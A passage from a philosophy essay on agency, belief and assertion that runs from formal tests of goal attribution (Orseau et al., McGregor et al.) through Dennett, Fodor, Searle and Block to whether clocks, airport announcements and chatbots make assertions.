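The goal description can still be shorter than the table despite a few wrong turns. Each wrong turn takes about 4.9 bits to encode, because the 10% chance of error is split among three wrong exits. With two wrong turns out of ten, the total rises to about 17 bits, which is still less than the table. With three, it rises to about 22 bits, which is more than the table.

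Now suppose somebody moves the charger. The table still predicts the same turns as before. If the robot can find out where the charger has gone, the goal description predicts new turns, which the observer can read off her map. To match those predictions for all 64 places the charger could be, she would need 64 tables, or 1,280 bits. If the robot heads for the old place instead, it might want to be there, or it might want the charger and falsely believe the charger is still there. The observer could test this by letting the robot see the charger along the way.

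*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour on learning that its actions had different effects. Moving the charger changes what a left turn leads to, but a robot that merely follows a table keeps turning left.

But Bennett requires more than adapting to the move. If the charger gives off a radio signal that is strongest along the shortest route, a robot that always follows the strongest signal will also find the charger in its new place. One rule linking a stimulus to a movement then predicts everything the robot does, and attributing a goal to the robot adds nothing to the prediction.

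The figures also leave out the bits needed to describe the map and a method for finding shortest routes. Describing these would take far more than the 12.5 bits that the goal saves on one journey, so they are worth having only if the observer can reuse them for many journeys or many robots. This fits Dennett's requirement that a believer's behaviour be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance.

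The same test applies to the chess program that brings its queen out early. "Its queen usually moves in the first few turns" predicts this as well as a desire to get the queen out would, and is simpler. The desire would explain more if the program also did various things that had only their usefulness in freeing the queen in common, such as moving whichever pawn was in the way.

### Formal tests of agency

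Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They describe a device by a function that takes the history of its inputs and outputs and gives probabilities for its next output. They describe an agent by a goal and a model of its environment, and assume that it takes the best action for that goal apart from occasional errors. Any system can be described in both ways, and the test measures how well each description works.

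An observer starts with a range of possible devices and a range of possible agents, and gives each one a weight. She then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is if the system is one of the devices (M_d) and if it is one of the agents (M_g). If she began with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues first discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without any search through future moves. Describing it as a device would require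 listing an enormous number of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

They then ran the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices determined each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table converts their results to bits. The lower figure marks the better description, and a gap of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one.

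| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of the necessary 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The roundabout route still counted as the behaviour of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction would have led there. The switch between balloons counted only because the agent model allowed the goal to change. Without that allowance, the agent description of the switch grew to 133 bits, longer than the device description.

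The test also classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals they had allowed, so the test showed that the triangle wasn't after a balloon but never compared the goal of avoiding walls with the rule.

The result also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If she counts only the length of a description, a device description can include a complete planning program followed by a goal. The shortest device description is then never longer than the agent description plus that program, which limits the advantage of describing a system in terms of goals. If she also counts computing time, planning time counts against devices but not agents, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest penalising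 goals more heavily to compensate. Dennett could reply that each measure gives an objective result, but we would still need to know which measure determines whether something is a believer.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask a more general question: which systems behave as though they were pursuing some goal? They represent a system's behaviour as a transducer, a mathematical object that gives probabilities for the next output and, after producing an output and receiving an input, becomes another transducer. They represent beliefs and desires together as a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and records, unseen by the system, whether it has succeeded. They count an attribution as permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

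By this standard every system has permissible beliefs and goals, because any behaviour is optimal in an environment where success doesn't depend on what the system does. McGregor and colleagues also prove the stronger result that for every deterministic behaviour, meaning one that involves no chance, there is a teleo-environment in which only that behaviour is optimal. We can always imagine an environment where the system cannot succeed if it acts in any other way. The theorem covers simple thermostats, clocks and the lectern. Random behaviour is never the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well.

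Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. The theorem defeats any test that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour, but not one that also counts the bits needed to state the goal. To say that the robot must take exactly these ten turns or fail, an observer has to specify the ten turns, which takes the same 20 bits as the table. McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions rules out such goals for the same reason. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions would often be fruitful, and admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which permissible attributions are better.

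More interesting attributions can also compete. In one of the paper's examples, a system either succeeds on its first step and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell which has happened. To succeed from then on, it must do A in X but B in Y. Even if X is much more likely, the best policy is always to do B, because in X the system has already succeeded. An observer who sees only the later behaviour is permitted to say either that the system is sure it is in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X and doesn't care what happens there.

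Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about hidden features of the world, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal. They therefore compare an interpretation with the system's internal dynamics rather than with rival predictions. Their approach requires an internal state that can be interpreted as the belief, but that state need not be a stored sentence.

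### What a thermostat's beliefs are about

Even if a thermostat has beliefs, nothing about the device itself makes them beliefs about temperature, since the same mechanism could control a water tank. Dennett therefore proposes describing these beliefs with blanks, such as "the A is too F".

He then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more causes or effects, which makes it harder to find another job the same device could do. A state that responds to shivering, spoken reports, and the place and time of year, and that leads to buying fuel,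 can hardly be about the level of a tank.

Dennett says that eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, even for human beings. He borrows Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except for some difference that we could never detect, such as the chemical composition of what its inhabitants call water. If someone swapped you for your double there, you would carry on as before, just as a simple thermostat would if an engineer wired it to a tank. The swap requires an entire duplicate planet for a person, but only a new sensor and switch for a thermostat. Dennett concludes that the differences are of degree, and that there is no "magic moment" at which a system begins to represent the world.

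Dennett's account also reverses the order of explanation that a representationalist would expect, which is to find representations inside a thing and then credit it with beliefs. Dennett first finds that the intentional stance works, and then interprets some of the thing's internal states as representations because of the part they play in controlling its behaviour.

The account explains well why a simple thermostat's states have so little definite content, but it is less successful with finer distinctions. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits, squared, is 49. Their framework can't separate the two beliefs, because both describe the same state of the world. Adding sensors to a thermostat wouldn't separate them either. We would need to know how the system reasons, for example whether it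 takes longer to answer one question than the other.

### Searle's objection

John Searle thought that this approach confused having a mind with behaving as if one did. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he quoted McCarthy's statement that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and objected that a theory of mind should explain how people differ from thermostats. He argued that a theory on which both have beliefs fails to do this. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compared "I am thirsty" with "my lawn is thirsty". We use the first to report a real mental state, and the second only to describe the lawn as behaving in some ways as if it were thirsty. Searle called this "as if" intentionality. He added that if we ignored the difference, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

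The example of running water works only against pure interpretationism. We can already predict where the water will go from the slope, so attributing a desire to the water adds nothing, and both Dennett's requirement and Bennett's unity condition rule it out. Searle's deeper claim is that a system could pass any such test and still have no beliefs. Dennett refuses to distinguish systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they did. He thinks trying to do so would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision.

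Bennett reports a further reply, against the idea that beliefs are intrinsic. If they were, one could discover everything an animal believes by examining that animal alone. Dennett and Bennett both deny this, because what an animal believes depends partly on how it does and would interact with its surroundings. Dennett also argues that animals' beliefs get their content from what natural selection designed them to do. Bennett isn't convinced, and asks how people attributed beliefs for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution.

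This reply does not fully answer Searle, who mainly wanted to distinguish states that have meaning regardless of any observer from those that have it only because someone describes them that way. A belief could depend on an animal's surroundings without depending on observers. Dennett's best answer is that his patterns don't depend on observers either, since the Martians would be wrong to overlook them. The two then disagree about whether belief requires anything more than a sufficiently rich pattern of this kind.

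Searle thought that intentionality requires a connection with consciousness, and later argued that an unconscious mental state must at least be able to become conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject such a link. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Searle could reply that we would only be presuming they had beliefs and desires. But the example suggests that we don't ordinarily need to decide whether something is conscious before attributing beliefs to it.

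The missing ingredient might instead be an inner structure that matches the beliefs we attribute. Dennett thinks some version of this idea will probably turn out to be true of human brains, since he can't see how else a finite brain could learn so many new things so quickly. But he regards it as a hypothesis about how the brain produces the pattern in our behaviour, and he would still count us as believers if it proved false.

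## Representationalism and the demand for stored contents

Dennett thinks brains probably have inner structure that matches our beliefs, but that something could have beliefs without it. Jerry Fodor thought that belief consists in having such structure. *Psychosemantics* (1987), his main defence of this view, claims that believing something and hoping for it differ only in the role that the inner representation plays, which is the representationalist view of attitudes. It also claims that thinking is a process in which such representations cause one another.

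If both claims are right, a thought can't cause anything unless the thinker contains an item with the same content. Fodor's slogan for this was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". It requires a stored item only for thoughts that cause something, not for everything we can truly say someone believes.

### Fodor's arguments

Fodor was struck that when Sherlock Holmes explains how he solved a case, his report of what led him to his conclusion is also an argument that the conclusion is true. In ordinary thinking, too, the thoughts that cause a conclusion are often good reasons for it. For example, Ann remembers that the museum closes on Mondays, notices that it is Monday, and concludes that the museum is closed. Fodor's argument from such cases runs roughly as follows.

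1. Thoughts regularly cause other thoughts that their contents support.
2. A physical state has its effects because of its physical properties, and its content is not one of these.
3. Something must therefore keep the effects of thoughts in line with their contents.
4. Computers show how this can happen. A symbol's physical form determines what the machine does with it, and a programmer can arrange for the results to make sense given what the symbols mean. No other explanation on offer works.
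5. Thoughts that cause other thoughts are therefore probably symbols of this kind, physical items that carry their contents.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. In the 1980s the obvious rival was the neural network, in which no single unit has to stand for anything. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that such a network either implements a system of symbols or fails to explain how people think.

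Their main evidence was that thought is systematic, which Fodor had also argued in an appendix to *Psychosemantics*.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is what we would expect if thinkers build both thoughts from the same parts. If each thought were a single state without parts, it would be a coincidence.
3. Thoughts therefore probably have parts that thinkers can rearrange, as sentences do.

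Thought is also productive, in that people can keep forming new thoughts. A finite brain could hardly do this without building them from reusable parts. Fodor put less weight on this argument because nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so a critic can deny that the capacity is unlimited.

A chess program's record of the board has the structure Fodor was looking for. A program that can record a white queen on d4 and a black knight on e5 can also record a white knight on d4 and a black queen on e5. A thermostat's metal strip has no parts that could be rearranged to represent something else.

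### Core cases and the queen

Fodor knew that people attribute many beliefs for which nobody would expect to find a stored item. You probably believed before reading this sentence that no pope has played in a World Cup final, but you had probably never thought about it. Chandler (2000) explains in *On Being Inexplicit* that Fodor dealt with such cases by comparing belief to water. We call muddy and salty liquids water, but chemists found that H₂O accounts for the properties we cared about. Pure samples are the core cases and the rest are derivative. Similarly, Fodor's core cases of belief are those in which a representation with the right content causes the behaviour. He allowed us to attribute beliefs in the derivative cases, but denied that those attributions explain anything.

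Fodor has an answer to Dennett's example of the chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program computes over representations of actual and possible positions, so those must be explicit. The advice about the queen needs to be explicit only if consulting it is one of the program's steps, and Fodor assumed that Dennett's program never consults it. On that assumption, the thought "better get the queen out early" never occurs in the program, so representationalism doesn't require a stored item for it.

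That position is consistent, but it doesn't show that the designer's remark is false or useless. Opponents could learn from it how to beat the program. Fodor would say that the remark only summarised the program's habits, which the scoring formula and the order of search explain. The comparison with water is less helpful here than it looks. Muddy water quenches thirst because most of it is H₂O, and you may be able to derive a belief about popes from things you have stored, but the rival program had nothing comparable from which to derive advice about queens.

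Chandler thinks the remark describes a tacit desire. He says a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about and no internal state that represents the outcome and activates the trait. One of his examples is a fungus that forms a loop and strangles a roundworm when the worm rubs against it. He applies this to the chess program by supposing that its design had the function of getting the queen out early. But Dennett's example depends on the habit being an accidental weakness of the design. If functions come from what a designer was trying to achieve, the program doesn't meet Chandler's definition.

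Chandler's appeal to function works better against another of Fodor's worries. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, so if conforming to a law were enough for believing it, planets would believe Kepler's laws. Fodor denies that they do, on the grounds that no state representing the laws causes their motion. Chandler can reach the same conclusion without requiring inner sentences, because a planet's motion has no function and so the planet can't be relying on the laws to achieve anything.

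### Dennett's replies to Fodor

In his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett complains that Fodor begins by praising how well talk of beliefs and desires works, which nobody in the debate denied. Dennett himself had praised it for years. He wanted an argument from its usefulness to the conclusion that each belief is a separate inner cause. He found only the suggestion that, since we can't give up such talk, we had better try to hold on to it.

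Dennett also notices a gap between Fodor's conclusion and the ordinary notion of belief. Fodor posits inner states that can be true or false and that help to cause behaviour. A scientist might find states that meet both conditions but don't correspond well to anything we would call a belief, which leaves open whether the discovery would vindicate the ordinary notion. Dennett compares this to the history of genetics, where treating genes as discrete units was a very productive oversimplification. Biologists needed it to discover the molecular details, which then fitted the original idea rather badly. He recommends pursuing Fodor's theory in the same spirit.

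Dennett says that someone who rejects Fodor's realism could recast all the arguments in Fodor's appendix to suit a rival view. He doesn't show how, but it is fairly easy to see for the argument from systematicity. An interpretationist can say that we wouldn't credit someone with the thought that John loves Mary unless her behaviour also showed that she could tell it apart from the thought that Mary loves John. Systematicity would then be part of what we require of a believer. We could still reasonably ask what mechanism enables people to meet the requirement, and Fodor's answer might be right for people without being right for every possible believer.

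Dennett and Fodor disagree most deeply about what gives an inner state its content. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Dennett says a state's content depends on its function, the job it does for the system that has it. Fodor thought function had little to do with it, and that a state is about cats because it has a certain causal link to cats. Their test case was the frog, whose eyes trigger its tongue when a fly passes. Fodor objected that evolution doesn't settle whether the frog's state represents flies or little black things, since frogs that snapped at either would have eaten equally well. Dennett agrees, and says no further fact settles it either. He thinks it makes no sense to suppose that the frog really has one belief when everything about its life favours attributing another.

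One can accept Dennett's view of content and still require each belief to have its own inner state with causal effects. A representationalist of this sort would look inside the system to find these states and work out what they mean from what they do there. Her position is less vulnerable to the frog example, but closer to interpretationism than Fodor wanted his to be.

Dennett also points out a tension in Fodor's work. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that no science could explain how people settle on their beliefs, because almost anything a person knows may be relevant. But the argument from Holmes relies on computers to show how one thought can lead sensibly to another. If nobody can explain in computational terms how people reach their beliefs, the argument is weakest for beliefs, the states it was meant to cover.

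### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block raised a different objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), without arguing for inner sentences. He argued that two systems could behave in exactly the same way, and be disposed to go on doing so, even though only one was intelligent. His target was a version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine. The version Block considered defines intelligence as the ability to produce sensible replies to whatever the judge types.

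Block supposes that the test lasts an hour. Only so many characters can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers goes through them and keeps every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. They might, for instance, keep the replies that Block's aunt would give. They then load the collection into a machine.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, it searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though its replies always make sense, whether the judge changes the subject, tells a joke or asks what the machine meant ten minutes ago. The replies make sense because a programmer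 has already considered that exact conversation.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only 100 sensible things to say at each turn, 50 turns would allow 10¹⁰⁰ different conversations, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that this doesn't matter because his opponents were defining intelligence, and a definition of intelligence fails if something could in principle satisfy it without being intelligent.

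Block's machine stores more sentences than everyone who has ever lived put together, so it isn't evidence that belief requires stored contents. It lacks any process in which one content leads to another. If the judge says that her cat has died, the machine matches a string of characters without inferring that she is sad. It also isn't systematic, because erasing one conversation would remove the replies in it and leave every other reply unchanged. Fodor made a similar point about people who learn a language from a phrase book, who may know how to ask for the station but not how to ask for anything else. The machine therefore fits Fodor's theory, but it fits equally well with any theory on which it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

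An interpretationist might answer that anything small enough to fit in a room must use some cleverer method than looking up whole conversations, so a long, sensible conversation remains excellent evidence of intelligence. This is surely right about evidence, but an interpretationist who gives this answer abandons interpretationism's claim that being a believer consists in being predictable in a certain way.

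She might instead accept that the machine has beliefs. The test of economy from the robot example supports this, since "it says what Block's aunt would say" is far shorter than the table. Most people find this hard to believe, though an interpretationist could reply that our intuitions about an object larger than the universe are weak evidence.

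## Whether clocks and other instruments assert anything

Block's machine would type sensible sentences for an hour, but we might still doubt that it had told the judge anything, because telling seems to take more than producing the right words. People also say that a clock "tells" the time, which raises the same doubt in a simpler form.

### Two kinds of meaning

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". When we say that a child's spots mean measles, we are using what he called natural meaning. If the child turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. When we say that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, we are using non-natural meaning. This can be true even if the conductor has miscounted and there are empty seats. The conductor meant something by ringing the bell, whereas nobody meant anything by the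 spots, and Grice explained non-natural meaning by what people intend.

A clock face fits neither natural nor non-natural meaning well. The position of an accurate clock's hands is correlated with the time of day, much as smoke is with fire, which suggests natural meaning. But we also say "The clock says three, but it's really ten past", which would be a contradiction if the clock said three in the way that smoke means fire. Non-natural meaning doesn't fit much better, because nobody moves the hands to three in order to tell us something, whereas the conductor rings the bell for that purpose.

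Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, borrow a category from biology that suits the clock better, that of a signal. A signal is a trait or behaviour designed to convey information, whether by natural selection or by a person. The bright skin of an Amazonian tree frog signals that the frog is toxic. If a mutant has the colours without the poison, its skin still means that it is toxic. A signal can therefore be false, and it can occur without anyone intending to communicate at that moment. Green and Michel count doorbells and odometers as signalling devices, and a clock face clearly belongs with them. They think a machine can also signal with sentences, but they hold that this falls far short of assertion.

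### Three accounts of assertion

Suppose a church clock strikes three just as Ben says to Ann, "It is three." Almost everyone would agree that Ben has made an assertion, but philosophers disagree about why.

One account grew out of Grice's work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Ben asserts that it is three if he meets three conditions:

1. He intends his words to make Ann believe that it is three.
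2. He intends her to recognise that intention.
3. He intends her to believe it partly because she recognises that intention.

Kent Bach and Robert Harnish gave a related definition of assertion in 1979. Ben meets it by expressing both the belief that it is three o'clock and the intention that Ann believe it too. In their sense, a speaker expresses a belief by intending the hearer to take the speaker's words as a reason to think the speaker has that belief. Liars intend this too, so they also make assertions.

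The clock fails the first condition, because it doesn't intend anything. The people who installed it intended passers-by to believe that it was three whenever it struck three, but they didn't need anyone to recognise that intention. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would have the same effect if he came across it by accident, but he learns something from the drawing only if he thinks somebody drew it to inform him. The clock is like the photograph. Ann can trust it because its mechanism keeps time, even if she never thinks about why anyone put it there.

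Some human assertions don't meet Grice's conditions either. A suspect who keeps repeating a denial asserts it each time, even if he has no hope that anyone will believe it. So we shouldn't conclude that clocks assert nothing merely because they lack the intentions Grice requires.

Another account defines assertion by the commitment a speaker takes on. The idea goes back to Peirce, who compared asserting something to signing a contract. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), divides this commitment into two parts. If Ben tells Ann "It's three", he is accountable, which means other people may criticise him if it is not three. He also has what Marsili calls discursive responsibility, which means that if Ann asks "Is that true?", he must give her a reason, refer her to someone whose word he relied on, or take back what he said. If he had said "I guess it's three", he could have answered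 that he didn't really know. Marsili adds that an asserter must take on the commitment by explicitly presenting the content as true.

The clock takes on neither part. Ann may be annoyed with it for being slow, but she can't fairly blame it, and it would be absurd to ask it how it knows. Marsili notes that a challenge can be out of place for two reasons. If someone says "I am uttering a sentence", it would be odd to ask whether that is true, because the answer is obvious. It would also be odd to ask this about "Eat the damn cake!", because someone who gives an order has made no claim to defend. Challenging the clock is more like the second case, because the time may not be obvious, but the clock has no duty to defend it.

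A third account defines assertion by a rule that governs it. Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996 that one must assert only what one knows. Anyone who makes an assertion is subject to this rule, even if they break it. If Ben is guessing when he says "It is three", he has still made an assertion, though an improper one. Other philosophers have suggested weaker rules, which require only that the statement be true, that the speaker believe it, or that the speaker have good reason to believe it.

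If a clock knows nothing, it can't obey Williamson's rule, but it could obey a rule of truth by striking three only at three o'clock. We expect this of clocks. Freiman and Miller (2020) point out in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that we have expectations about how instruments ought to behave, but not about how the sun or the moon ought to. But a standard we use to judge a product need not be a rule that binds the product. A bridge ought to bear the weight of a lorry, but one that collapses has not broken an obligation. Many philosophers think a speaker must understand a rule, or commit to it, before it can apply to that speaker's words, and the clock, unlike Ben, can do neither.

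### Belief and answerability

A speaker can assert something, and be answerable for it, without believing it. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism but knows that the evidence supports evolution. When Stella tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, she asserts it, and if a pupil asks how scientists know, she owes an answer. Lack of belief therefore doesn't show that a clock can't assert that it is three, so the question doesn't depend on whether interpretationists or representationalists are right about belief.

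Something can also have beliefs without being answerable for anything. A dog may believe that its owner is at the door, but nobody can require it to give reasons when it barks. If McCarthy is right, even a thermostat has beliefs. An interpretationist who credited an elaborate clock with a belief about the time would therefore still have to show that the clock asserts it. Nor does the absence of a stored belief prove that an instrument asserts nothing. Freiman and Miller report that Billy Wheeler makes this argument by asking why instruments shouldn't be able to testify if people can testify to things they don't believe.

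The capacity for belief may not be enough to make something an asserter. Bernard Williams thought that our concept of assertion also depends on being able to decide whether to say what one believes. In 1973 he considered a machine whose internal state leads directly to the results it prints. If it prints something false, it has broken down and isn't lying. Unlike Stella, the machine can't decide whether to say what it believes.

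Philip Nickel replied in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) that designers can build insincerity into a machine. Freiman and Miller give real examples. A call centre's recorded message may tell callers that they are third in line because the designers think this number will stop them hanging up, and car makers set speedometers to read higher than the car's true speed. But these machines work as their makers intended. If the recorded message is a lie, the company told it and is to blame for it.

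### Quasi-assertion

Even if machines don't assert things as people do, a name for what a talking machine does may be useful. Freiman and Miller call it quasi-assertion or quasi-testimony. To count as either, the output must be in language, and the machine's makers must have designed it to produce this output in a way that seems to users sufficiently like human testimony. The output must also conform to a norm borrowed from, or similar to, the norm for human testimony in the same situation.

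A photograph doesn't count as an assertion, because it isn't linguistic, but the date stamped in its corner does, because we immediately take it to tell us when the picture was taken. A speaking clock's announcement on the telephone counts too. A church clock striking three is a harder case, because three strokes of a bell are hardly a sentence, although the numbers in a date stamp aren't one either.

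Requiring the output to conform to a norm seems too strong. A person who speaks without evidence breaks the norm but still asserts something, so a badly maintained speaking clock should presumably still count as quasi-asserting. It would be better to require only that the norm apply to the output.

Freiman and Miller add "quasi" because they see four differences between people and instruments. People can be playful, as when a flight attendant announces that anyone caught smoking will have to leave the aircraft immediately. Machines follow scripts and can't easily change the subject. They also make different mistakes from people. An automatic system once charged a driver 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol, which no human cashier would do. Finally, machines lack the moral worth that people have.

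All four differences still separate people from clocks. But Freiman and Miller warned in 2020 that they would have to rethink the notion if machines became playful or could move beyond their scripts, and chatbots built on language models now do both. Chatbots still make some mistakes that people wouldn't, but people also differ in the mistakes they make, so this seems a poor reason to deny that chatbots assert things. Moral worth is the difference that matters most for chatbots, and nobody can establish whether a machine has it by examining what the machine says.

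### Speaking for someone else

Nickel thought that machines could be speakers to a substantial degree, but that responsibility for what they say lies with people or companies, or with nobody. His model was a father who makes a request to a shopkeeper by sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. Philosophers call this a proxy speech act, and they call the person the proxy speaks for the principal. A proxy may disagree with the principal, as when a woman who voted against the money for a new bus station announces that the city council approves it.

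Green and Michel ask what a machine would need to act as a proxy, and imagine two machines that deal with speeding drivers. The first, Traffic I, is a set of cameras connected to a program that writes letters. The program might write to a driver that he was doing 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and must pay 50 euros. Green and Michel say that Traffic I signals this in words, but they doubt that it makes an assertion, because it has no objectives of its own.

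Green and Michel's second machine, RobotCop, patrols the hard shoulder, predicts accidents, questions drivers, and has some discretion to fine them or let them off with a warning. They argue that RobotCop would assert things on behalf of the police, because its behaviour would be best explained by attributing beliefs and objectives to it. This is an interpretationist's test, but they also require inner representations with the form of sentences, as Fodor did. They speak of objectives rather than intentions because some kinds of intention seem to require consciousness. They don't think RobotCop needs Grice's further intention, that the driver recognise what it intends, to assert something. They claim only that such a machine is possible.

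That leaves Traffic I's letters without an author, although the driver presumably has to pay just as he would if a clerk had written to him. Green and Michel's discussion of conditional assertions suggests a solution. Someone who asserted in October 2020 that Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won had not asserted that Biden would tackle it, but became committed to that claim once Biden won. Similarly, if a town announces that anyone its cameras catch speeding must pay a fine, it is committed to the contents of each letter, even if nobody in the town hall reads them.

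The same idea applies to the church clock. If the parish has told people they can rely on the clock, it has in effect committed itself in advance to its being three o'clock whenever the clock strikes three. Ann could then complain to the parish if the clock were wrong, even though nobody had asserted anything when it struck. A householder has made no such commitment to visitors who look at the hall clock.

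The philosopher Sanford Goldberg raises a difficulty with attributing an instrument's particular readings to its makers. Suppose Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer reads 38.2°C. The makers may have vouched for the thermometer's general reliability, but not for this reading. By contrast, when Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she vouches for that specific claim.

Freiman and Miller reply that people sometimes pass on messages without vouching for them. A constable on patrol asks a paperboy how his wife is. The paperboy asks a woman on a balcony, who asks a neighbour, and the answer "She's fine" comes back along the same chain. Only the wife vouches for its truth, but the others are still responsible for passing it on correctly. If the paperboy had invented the reply, the constable could blame him, whereas Sam can't blame the thermometer.

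### The airport announcement

At many airports, a computer now makes much the same announcements about departures and gate changes that an employee once read out. Freiman and Miller ask why an announcement should be an assertion when the employee makes it but not when the computer does. The two have the same function and sound the same, and passengers learn from them in the same way. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements "fake testimony", but she agrees that a passenger who finds out that the voice is artificial has no less reason to believe it.

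Green and Michel object that this argument assumes an announcement's function makes it a speech act, which is just what someone who thinks assertion requires intentions would deny. They also ask why we would need the word "quasi-assertion" if the argument succeeded.

I would add nothing to the machine to explain what the two announcements have in common, since the airline explains it.

Suppose an airline employee reads from a screen that a flight now leaves from gate 14. She may have no opinion of her own, because she is speaking for the airline. If the gate is wrong, passengers who miss the flight will complain to the airline, just as they would if a computer had made the announcement, because in both cases they relied on the airline's word. With the computer, they lose someone who could repeat the number if they misheard it, who might notice that the airport has no gate 14, and who would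 be to blame if she had made it up. The comparison gives good reason to think the airline makes an assertion either way, but little reason to think the computer does.

Courts have begun to treat chatbots similarly. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for misleading claims that its website's chatbot made to consumers. The court rejected the practice's defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper notes that a 2024 Canadian decision is consistent with this one, and takes both as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like the fixed text on a website. A court can therefore hold a company liable without deciding whether its chatbot asserted anything.

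### Chatbots

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions themselves. First, being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. Researchers complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents falsehoods as facts, but not when it writes a short story on request. Third, unlike clocks, chatbots can often defend or explain what they have said, or withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

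Petruzella (2025) argues in *The Inconsistency Critique* that we already treat what chatbots say as testimony. We tell a chatbot "That's not right", accept its corrections and get frustrated when it is evasive, but we only check whether a thermometer is working properly. Petruzella uses this to argue that it is inconsistent to dismiss whatever chatbots say about their own inner states. But how people behave towards chatbots doesn't establish that chatbots assert things. A user may type "That's not right" simply because it tends to produce a better answer.

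Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. One trained further to be accurate may meet the first, but they think it still fails the second.

As Williams and Bayne explain, listeners can sanction a speaker in this sense only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer is sensitive to what users think of its readings, but they can't sanction it, because nothing is bad for it. For anything to be bad for a system,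 the system would probably have to be conscious or care about something.

This is stricter than Marsili's accountability, which requires only that others be entitled to criticise the speaker. A dying man who no longer cares what people think of him can still assert that his brother shot him. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is at least the kind of being that has interests. But if a speaker can assert something when none of his interests are at stake, it is less clear why having interests matters to assertion.

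Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models can't assert anything because they can't cooperate.

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the other person, meaning a disposition to give proper weight to what that person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. In a joint conversation, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return.
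3. We don't owe it to present-day language models. Someone who closes the window while a model is still answering has nothing to apologise for.
4. These models therefore don't have discursive respect for us, and so can't be cooperative speakers.
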